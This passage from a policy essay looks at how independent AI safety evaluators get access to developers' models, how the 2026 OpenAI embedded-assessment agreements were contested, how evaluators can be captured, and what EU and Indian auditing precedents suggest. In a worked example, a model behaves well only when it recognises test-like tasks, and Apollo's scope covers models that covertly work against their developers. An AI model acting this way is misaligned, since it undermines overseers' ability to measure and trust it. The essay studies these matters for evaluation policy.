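On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Because the sources were anonymous and the talks were changing quickly, the story is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what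 they got.

Both measures would protect secrets but would weaken the assessment somewhat. An employee is less likely to mention a worry to an evaluator if a colleague is watching, and a small evaluation organisation might not have enough people for a separate team at each developer.

Talking to evaluators had also begun to look risky for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the company's norms for dealing with outsiders. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access.

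This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. But Korbak and colleagues also asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a broker should want the same. Without them, an employee who answers a researcher's question has to guess whether doing so could get them fired.

### The four November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their main terms.

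| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staff | Six | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person | Unclear | Interpretability researchers, number unclear |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the model's internals |
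| Payment | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Right to disclose limits | Yes, including the effect of redactions | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI declined | Unclear | Unclear |

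METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, and it has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well. Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

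The biggest improvement on the 2025 contracts is the evaluator's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected Transluce's conclusions.

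Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the terms bar it from publishing any results about such models. This is a serious gap because a main argument for embedded assessments is that they can examine risks from models the public never sees. OpenAI's decisions on extra access are also final in practice unless Transluce can persuade someone higher up.

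Restrictions on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff could make it hard to report some of what it learns. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would probably make an employee with a complaint about the company give up.

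Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to talk to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that of an "employee-like" arrangement.

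Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the evaluators were credible, but he concluded that they fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The agreements also fall short of the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and the same access as employees who do similar work.

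### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's denial

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". Faisal (2026) reported both statements on 5 December in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* and said the talks were continuing.

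Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, so they may disagree mainly about what happens next. If OpenAI planned to start with access to part of one model's training and expand it later, Chen has a point. If OpenAI made no firm commitment to expand it, the initial access could be all that Apollo gets.

The published description of the assessment was vague enough to allow this argument. OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions of a model saved at different points in training), along with "relevant" training data. But it did not name the models or explain who would select them.

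Apollo set out to test four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests didn't bring out such behaviour, that models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Access to part of one model's training would mostly help test the first claim, and only for that model. This supports Nightingale's view, quoted by Faisal, that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

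Apollo might have anticipated OpenAI's limits on its access. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo signed anyway, which is understandable when the alternative may be no access at all.

The dispute suggests that meta-transparency is worth having, because the public learned about the problem within weeks instead of discovering a thin report months later. But the company publicly rebuked Apollo, which still needed its cooperation, and an evaluator more afraid of losing access might have kept quiet.

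### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

Developers have a good reason to want some control over reports, because revealing a training method to competitors can't be undone in the way that an unfair criticism can be corrected. Evaluators working on site may also come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that this makes the risk of leaks greater than in remote testing, and suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site and imposing cooling-off periods.

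A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The developers' argument justifies withholding a secret, at least for a while, but not letting the developer alone decide what is secret, because the developer is the subject of the report and will find it easy to believe that an embarrassing paragraph is commercially sensitive.

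### Testing six clauses on one finding

Suppose our researcher gets the activations she wanted from developer A, along with some training records. She finds that the model misbehaves on 30% of ordinary tasks, but on only 4% of the same tasks when they contain signs of a test. The records suggest that an automated grader scored the model's work during training on tasks with a distinctive format, and that the model learned to behave well when it sees that format.

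The grader's design is a genuine trade secret that a competitor could copy. It is also the most worrying evidence in her report, because developer A is using the same grader to train its next model.

If the contract covers only the model's answers, the researcher can report the two percentages but will never learn the cause. A better contract would name her research question, the models she can study, the kinds of records she needs, and the dates of any later stages of access. Neither side should be able to narrow the scope without the other's written agreement. She also needs a way to ask for more records, because no contract can list those that outsiders don't know exist.

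**Reasons for refused requests.** Developer A might refuse to show the researcher the grader's instructions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers grant additional requests unless they have a specific reason not to, and that they share the reason. If developer A writes that the instructions are a trade secret, the broker can suggest that the researcher read them on the company's premises without taking a copy. If developer A still refuses, she can report the refusal and the reason.

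A review deadline prevents a developer from holding up a report until its next model is out and then calling the finding outdated, when the new model may well have the same fault. For example, developer A could have 20 business days to object to anything in the report, after which silence counts as consent. The deadline doesn't settle whether a detail such as the grader is secret, since developer A can still object on the last day. Fixing the fault could take longer than the review, and the 90 days customary in security research would be a reasonable limit for it, with extensions only if publication would put people in danger.

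Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request cuts to any non-public information, which could include almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. A better agreement would limit cuts to a short list of secrets, which might cover model weights, security details, customers' data and unpublished training methods. But the grader is an unpublished training method, so developer A could still cut the whole explanation.

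The contract therefore also needs a list of what the developer can't cut: the conclusion, the measured results, how confident the researcher is, and whether other models may have the same problem. She could then write that the cause appears to be a training method that developer A is still using. This would warn readers about the danger to the next model while revealing very little about the grader to competitors.

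**A public note when cuts are material.** If developer A objects even to that sentence, the researcher can state publicly that the company removed evidence about the cause and that readers can't check her explanation without it. She must be the one to decide whether a cut is material, because otherwise developer A could redact the note too. Readers learn from the note that the report is incomplete, but not that the next model may be affected.

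Of the six clauses, only the one appointing a neutral referee could get the disputed sentence published. The referee would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the full report, hear both sides, and decide within about ten days whether the wording reveals a secret. For the grader, a lawyer with a technical adviser would probably be enough.

Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is valuable because its members may be able to get a fault fixed even if the public never hears about it. But they belong to the board of one party to the dispute, so they are not well placed to decide what the public should read. The two sides should choose an outside referee before the study begins,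 when neither knows what the report will say.

Developer A may worry that a referee will misjudge the value of a secret. The contract could allow the referee only to choose between wordings or delay a passage, not to order the release of the grader's full design. The referee could also keep the withheld passage and release it after two years unless developer A shows that it is still a trade secret. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, most information similarly stopped being confidential after two years, but trade secrets did not.

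None of these clauses works quickly enough if a finding points to immediate danger, so the contract should let the researcher inform a suitable government body straight away, without waiting for a decision on redactions.

### What a broker could win for many researchers

The example broker obtains access for 96 projects a year. If these divide in proportion to the developers' shares, about 48 involve developer A, 29 developer B and 19 developer C. Negotiating once for all of them would save a lot of legal work, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends contract templates for that reason. The broker could also use the number of projects to negotiate better terms.

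An evaluator that turns down a poor contract may lose its place to one that accepts. But the broker can tell developer A that none of the 48 projects will go ahead unless every researcher gets the six clauses. Developer A would then have to give up a year of outside research, and explain why, if it refused even one clause. This works only if the researchers are prepared to wait. If developer A can offer the most cooperative ones a private deal, the others lose most of their bargaining power. The broker should at least ask for a clause that gives its researchers any better terms that developer A later offers to somebody else.

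A broker can also see patterns that a single evaluator cannot. Suppose developer A requests material cuts to 12 of its 48 reports, while developers B and C together request them in three of their 48. Each of the 12 researchers has seen only one cut, with a plausible explanation. The broker can see that developer A asks for cuts four times as often as the others. This might be because developer A grants deeper access and so has more secrets to protect. The broker can check this by comparing reports that used the same level of access.

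A permanent referee would be affordable too. If all 15 of these cases went to the referee and each took 12 hours at $500 an hour, the total would be $90,000, or 1.5% of the broker's $6 million budget. A lone evaluator would have to find a referee and persuade the developer to accept that person for a single report. The broker's referee would also build a record of decisions, so developer A couldn't call something a trade secret in one report after letting another researcher publish it.

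The broker could also publish every change of scope within a week, with the reason and each side's comments. A researcher with a complaint would then not face the choice between silence and a public quarrel that Apollo's head of research had to make personally.

Under collective terms, a bad clause in the broker's contract would affect every project at once. An evaluator with METR's reputation might get better terms by itself, so the contract should set a minimum and leave researchers free to ask for more. The contract would also help less with embedded assessments than with hosted access, because developer A is unlikely to let 48 separate research teams into its offices. The broker could ask to nominate the evaluators for the few embedded places and have the same referee settle disputes about their reports.

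The broker should insist on publishing its contract with the developer. Researchers could then read the terms before applying for access, and anyone could check whether the developer had weakened them at the next renewal.

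## Recognising cognitive capture

A broker could win all six of those clauses and still rarely use them. If its staff have come to assume that developer A is usually right about what is secret, they will send few disputes to the referee. This would be cognitive capture, and it is hard to spot because nobody has broken a rule or taken a favour.

The best account of how cognitive capture happens comes from banking. In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US regulators often sided with the banks on questions that were disputed at the time. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) thinks this was because many regulators sincerely believed that freer markets were good for the public, but partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. He calls this cultural capture. In his account, regulators are more likely to accept an opinion from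 people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know.

### Identity, status and relationships

Experimenters have sorted strangers into groups at random and found that people still trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Kwak describes an example from financial regulation. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. When an executive there mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

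The example broker's staff may have studied with developer A's engineers, use the same methods, and rent desks in the same building. They may think of themselves as part of "the safety community", which includes developer A's safety team but probably not the employment lawyer who wants to study the company's working conditions. Without meaning to, they could ask for more proof from the lawyer than from the engineers.

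Status can influence people even when it is arbitrary. In one experiment, participants in a bargaining game offered more money to people who had been labelled "stars" in a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak argues that bankers had wealth, glamour and difficult mathematics, and that regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had to rely on the reputation of those who could. AI developers have the same advantages, and they have also used models that the broker's staff have never seen. If a well-known engineer at a developer calls a researcher's request for a model's activations naive, the broker's staff may be too embarrassed to ask why.

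Relationships matter most when people expect to meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when fast colleagues could watch them from behind, but not if they rarely shared shifts with those colleagues. The example broker handles about 120 applications a year that concern developer A, so its staff deal with the same few people there every week and also see them at conferences, whereas they may deal with a particular researcher only once. Kwak quotes a blogger who felt "corrupted, a little" after a friendly meeting at the US Treasury where the only material benefit was cookies.

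The experiments establish that these influences exist, but can't establish how strong they would be in a broker. Kwak also accepts that close relationships help regulators get information. He expects cultural capture to matter most where the issues are technical, the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and the two sides have similar backgrounds and many friends in common. These conditions closely describe a broker's relationship with frontier AI developers.

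### The New York Fed's review and the Segarra recordings

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why the New York Fed had failed to foresee the financial crisis. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Beim could ask anyone anything, provided the results stayed secret. He and his team interviewed dozens of employees.

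Beim's report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and layers of review that weakened their findings. Some employees thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote and says senior officials asked him to remove it because it embarrassed them. He refused. He advised the New York Fed to hire people who asked difficult questions and to assess employees on their willingness to contradict their managers. The public saw the report only because a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

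Later that year the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, an experienced compliance lawyer, and stationed her inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. ProPublica reported that she worked there from November 2011 to May 2012 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Her on-site boss, Michael Silva, considered one deal "legal but shady". After a meeting about it, another examiner warned that tough questioning might make Goldman less willing to mention such deals in future. But the law already required Goldman to give the New York Fed information when asked.

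Segarra spent nearly seven months checking whether Goldman had a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and concluded that it had none that met the Fed's guidance. According to her and another examiner, specialists stationed at other banks agreed. In a meeting, Silva urged her to say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and needed to improve it dramatically. Her other manager had already advised her to sound less conclusive and say "definitely" less. Silva fired her a week after the meeting.

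The New York Fed says it fired Segarra only for her performance, and rejects the allegations about its supervision. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and she sometimes interrupts people on the recordings. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether her claims were true. Silva had a reasonable point, since Goldman's code of conduct did have a section on conflicts, but two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica thought it fell short of the policy the Fed's guidance required.

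The recordings therefore don't settle why she lost her job. They are better evidence that the culture Beim described had survived. He had warned that the search for consensus produced weaker language, and nearly three years later managers were still asking for it on those grounds. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* criticises Beim for treating capture as a managerial problem and missing its causes. Segarra's experience partly supports this, because hiring an outspoken examiner achieved little while her managers could insist that she agree with them. Broker staff who disagree with a decision should be able to put a dissent in the file, and the board should see it unedited.

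### What AI policy experts noticed

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society. They didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

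| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems, measures and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing policymakers through researchers | 10 |
| Information management: releasing or withholding information selectively | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Shared identity; relationships; job moves; capture of private bodies such as auditors; public relations | 3 to 6 each |
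| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

These figures record what a small, non-random group of experts considered important in early 2024. They don't measure how often companies used each method or whether it worked. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, and none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way bank regulators had identified with banks.

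Still, two of the findings are relevant to brokers. One expert thought that AI auditors were open to indirect influence because they spoke at the same events as people from industry, and a broker's staff would attend many of those events. Agenda-setting also scored highly, and it can lead to cognitive capture. If developers choose how everyone measures safety, an honest broker may use their measure for years without asking whether it is the right one.

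More recent work also points to the framing of debates. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found "narrative capture" to be among the most common methods. The dominant narratives included the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

### Five warning signs and how to check them

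Outsiders cannot observe a broker's beliefs directly, so they have to look at its behaviour. Each sign below can also appear at a healthy broker, so each comes with a check that helps distinguish a captured broker from a healthy one.

The broker may start using developers' terms without defining them. For example, it might write that developer A's safeguards are "robust", a word developer A uses for safeguards that its own staff have failed to break in a week. Specialists need shared vocabulary, and a borrowed term can be precise. A reviewer can check by asking two members of the broker's staff separately what the word means and what result would make them stop using it. If neither can name such a result, they have probably adopted developer A's conclusion along with its vocabulary.

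Criticism that softens between drafts may also be a sign of capture, but first drafts often overstate things, and a good editor removes claims that the evidence doesn't support. The broker should keep every draft and record the evidence behind each important change. An outsider can then read both versions, without knowing which came first, and judge which fits the evidence better. The broker can also compare reports on the three developers with reports on models from universities. If only the reports on developers become milder between drafts, careful editing is an unlikely explanation.

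A broker might move a threshold after a model crosses it. Suppose the example broker issues a public warning if a model's rate of misbehaviour differs by more than 20 percentage points between ordinary tasks and tasks that look like tests. Our researcher finds a gap of 26 points in developer A's model, and the staff propose raising the threshold to 30. They may be right, since the original number was probably a guess and they may have learned from experience that harmless models exceed it too. They can support this by listing those models. The broker should also describe the problem to outsiders, without giving any scores, and ask them where they would set the threshold.

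Another sign is that the broker stops consulting outside critics. For example, it might ask five for advice in its first year and only one in its third. There may be an innocent explanation. The other four may have been too busy, or one may have kept repeating a claim that the staff had shown to be wrong. Someone from outside can call them and ask. They can also check whether a critic ever changed a decision, because a broker can invite critics and ignore them. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial deregulation was making the system less stable. A Fed governor and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed's policy stayed the same.

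The last sign is that the broker's staff discourage requests they expect the developer to refuse. This is easy to miss because there are no refusals to count. For example, the staff tell our researcher not to bother asking for activations because developer A never grants them. This may be good advice, based on experience and meant to save her several weeks, but they should be able to produce the most recent refusal, with its date and reason. The broker can also send developer A a random sample of the requests that its staff would have dropped. If developer A grants four out of ten, the staff have been refusing requests on its behalf that it would have granted.

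A more general check is to have outsiders review the same evidence blind. Each year the broker could pick ten decisions at random and give the files to three reviewers, leaving out its own conclusions and, where possible, the developer's name. If the reviewers are harsher than the broker on three files and milder on three others, this looks like ordinary disagreement. But if they are harsher on seven and milder on none, the broker's staff should have to explain the difference. If the staff relied on something that isn't in the files, they should have recorded it.

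At least one reviewer should come from another field that deals with risk, such as aviation or medicine, because AI researchers may share the staff's assumptions. If each reviewer spends a day on each file at $1,000 a day, the exercise costs $30,000, or 0.5% of the broker's $6 million budget.

### Eight clean reports in a row

Suppose the example broker publishes a report every three months on how developer A treats outside researchers. After two years, none of the eight reports has found a serious fault. If independent reviewers with the same evidence would find one 30% of the time, and the reports are independent of each other, the chance of eight clean reports is

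0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

This apparently damning result proves nothing by itself, because it depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is an estimate. The chance of eight clean reports is 17% if reviewers would find a serious fault only 20% of the time, and 43% if they would find one only 10% of the time.

The reports aren't really independent either. They all concern the same company and probably the same contract, so one clean report makes another more likely. In the extreme case, where developer A's behaviour never changes, a 30% chance of a fault in the first report means a 70% chance that all eight are clean.

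A run of clean reports is also less surprising when people are watching many bodies. Among 20 honest brokers and evaluators, there is about a 70% chance that at least one would have eight clean reports in a row. A critic who looks only at that one will greatly overestimate how surprising its record is.

The chance that the broker is honest is not 5.8%, because it also depends on how common capture is. If 100 of 1,000 brokers are captured and never report a fault, all 100 will have eight clean reports, but so will about 52 of the 900 honest ones. Roughly a third of the brokers with a clean record are then honest. If only ten are captured, the share is 85%. A broker whose staff lack the skill, time or access to find faults will also produce clean reports.

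The calculation is a good reason to open the files and have reviewers re-examine the evidence for all eight reports blind. If the 30% estimate is right, they should find about 2.4 serious faults. The reports were probably accurate if the reviewers find none, but three faults would give the broker specific omissions to explain.

### The charge that effective altruists have captured evaluators

Some critics worry less about AI companies than about the effective altruism movement. They suspect that its members hire, fund and reassure each other until they can no longer judge AI fairly. Curi reported in September 2026 that critics had criticised people at METR for their ties to the movement and to AI companies. For instance, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.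 METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials point out that the field has always been small and close-knit.

People who distrust this emphasis on catastrophic risk disagree about which way it would bias an evaluator. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science council, had dismissed calls to slow AI down as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On that view, evaluators from the movement would find too much danger. The same story quoted Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who thought talk of existential risk suited the companies because it drew attention away from surveillance and AI's use in war. If she is right, evaluators with the same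 priorities could be helping the companies even if they miss no faults in the areas they study.

Kwak's three routes apply to a movement as much as to an industry. People can defer to a famous philosopher or a generous donor as easily as to a famous engineer. He gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which people often say industry has not captured, but which others accuse of serving environmental groups. People who want to work there probably care about the environment, just as people who join a safety evaluator probably worry about AI. These concerns may affect their judgement, but they are also a good reason to take the job.

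The fair way to test this charge is to reverse the warning signs. Staff may use terms such as "loss of control" without defining them, make their criticisms harsher between drafts, or lower thresholds after a model passes. They may also stop consulting people who think the danger is exaggerated or who study everyday harms, and assume that a reassuring result must be a mistake. The blind reviewers should include people from outside the movement. If independent reviewers would find a serious fault 30% of the time, the chance that eight reports in a row would all contain one is about one in 15,000. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the one for clean reports, and an evaluator may deliberately choose the systems that worry it most.

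No evaluator seems to have published the results of a test like this for either charge. The evidence against effective altruism, like the evidence Bak-Coleman collected about companies, consists mostly of ties. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that seem self-serving. Such an accusation may still be true, but there is good reason to ask the accuser for a finding that independent reviewers would have judged differently.

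### Can anyone disprove cognitive capture?

An accusation of cognitive capture is worthless as a description of a particular broker if it fits every possible outcome. A determined critic can treat the broker's praise of developer A as evidence of capture, its criticism of developer A as an attempt to protect its reputation, and its staff's denials as proof of how deep the capture goes.

Kwak concedes much of this. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part of his original paper was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Regulators may simply have reached their own view of the world. In his 2014 chapter, he accepts that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

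Direct evidence occasionally turns up. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, discusses an email from an official who led the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigations into complex mortgage investments. While the agency was deciding how far to pursue Goldman Sachs, the official wrote sympathetically of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak considered this a smoking gun. But he admits that he couldn't judge whether the agency would have won the broader case that one of its lawyers wanted to bring, so sympathy may not have been the only reason for its restraint.

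His main reply to the objection is that a regulator that guards only against bribery leaves itself open to every other kind of influence. This is a strong argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't justify accusing a particular broker.

An accusation should therefore be about decisions, which people can check. The claim that staff "think like developer A" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas the claim that they judge developer A more leniently than outsiders do on the same evidence could easily turn out to be false. The critic and the broker can agree in advance on the files, the reviewers and the result that would settle the question. For example, the critic might promise to withdraw the charge if the reviewers were milder than the broker at least as often as they were harsher. The broker has little reason to keep answering a critic who won't name any result that would change their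 mind, but it deserves more suspicion if it won't let anyone see the files, even in confidence.

Even if the broker failed such a test, nobody would know for certain why its staff were lenient, and the reason matters when choosing a remedy. Kwak notes that an official who sides with an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer, whereas people whose beliefs come from their friends and their sense of who they are can't easily see where those beliefs came from. He suggests, among other things, an independent devil's advocate who has to argue the other side. He also cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit lost their bias in their own favour after listing the weaknesses in their own case. The example broker could similarly ask any member of staff who accepts a refusal from developer A to write down, before closing the file, the best reasons for thinking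 that developer A is wrong.

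## Taking vetting, selection and payment away from developers

Blind reviews may keep a broker's staff fair, but a developer can still refuse the researchers the staff approve. It can also choose and pay whoever assesses its safety. Taking away one of these powers leaves the others in place. For example, Meta put the Oversight Board's money into a trust but kept its say over the trustees. OpenAI and Anthropic each picked the evaluators they invited inside in autumn 2026.

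European law has taken the vetting of researchers away from large online platforms, and an experiment in India took the selection and payment of auditors away from polluting factories. Brokers can learn from the results of both, though neither involved AI models.

### How Article 40 approves researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. For non-public data, they need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that oversees the Act in each member state.

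The Act and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set out the procedure for non-public data:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal. She proves that she belongs to a research organisation, declares that she has no relevant commercial interests and discloses her funding. She also explains why she needs the data and how she will protect it, and promises to publish her results free of charge.
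2. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or explains why it needs longer. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is a formal demand for the data. The request states when access must start and end and what security measures apply. The platform can suggest measures in advance, but the coordinator decides.
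4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the two permitted grounds: missing data or a significant vulnerability.
5. The coordinator rules within another 15 days. If the platform has claimed a vulnerability, the coordinator considers whether the claim is well supported, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned security measures already prevent it.
6. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

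The platform can also go to court. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform in Ireland may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request if it thinks the researcher should get no data. Once access begins, the platform can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the request allows it. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

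Under a rule like this, the example broker's developers couldn't have turned down 24 approved studies of their conduct without giving a reason. But the procedure would be slow for AI research. If a company used every step and access had to wait for mediation, the time limits would add up to about 33 weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so developer A could release three newer models before our researcher got access to the one she had requested.

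### What has happened since the portal opened

The portal opened in October 2025. In an earlier survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers planned to submit 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 requests by 19 May 2026. That is about a seventh of the planned pace, though people often overestimate how much they will do.

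By mid-September, the coordinators had not approved any, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election was rejected. They applied through the Dutch authority on the first day. In February the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they worked at their universities because the documents weren't in one of its official languages. The Dutch assessment turned out to be a non-binding opinion.

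Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the refusal they describe. They had treated the form like a grant application, when it was a legal procedure that called for their universities' lawyers and security officers. They had also applied before much of the official guidance came out. TikTok played no part in the refusal, so it isn't evidence of capture. But it suggests that a broker could help by employing one set of lawyers and security staff to prepare applications for dozens of researchers.

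The record is no better where platforms do the vetting, but it varies more. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejected about three quarters of the applications it handled itself, while TikTok approved about three quarters. A researcher's chances therefore seem to depend heavily on which company she wants to study. The Commission has at least enforced this part of the law. It fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan for improving researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

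Platforms also keep some influence over what data an approved researcher can get. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms take advantage of this by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymised statistics. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found the catalogues superficial so far, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to ask for.

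Moving the decision to a public authority also concentrates it. The Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of its survey. If it is short of staff, researchers across Europe will have to wait. If the companies based in Ireland gained undue influence over it, they would capture the vetting for most of the large platforms. Nothing in the record so far suggests that they have, and the duty to give reasons would help outsiders notice if they did.

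### What ChatGPT's designation could add

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties this brings, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then have a legal route to some of OpenAI's non-public data.

This route gives researchers only limited access, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. The regulation's examples of suitable data include the results of testing new features before launch, so a researcher might get records of how OpenAI tested a change to ChatGPT. A request for activations would probably fail because Article 40 covers data that a company holds, and activations don't exist until somebody runs the model. The designation applies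 to the ChatGPT service, so it probably doesn't cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants have to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old system and made these changes for the other 233:

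- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent teams carried out back-checks, which means they returned to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit.

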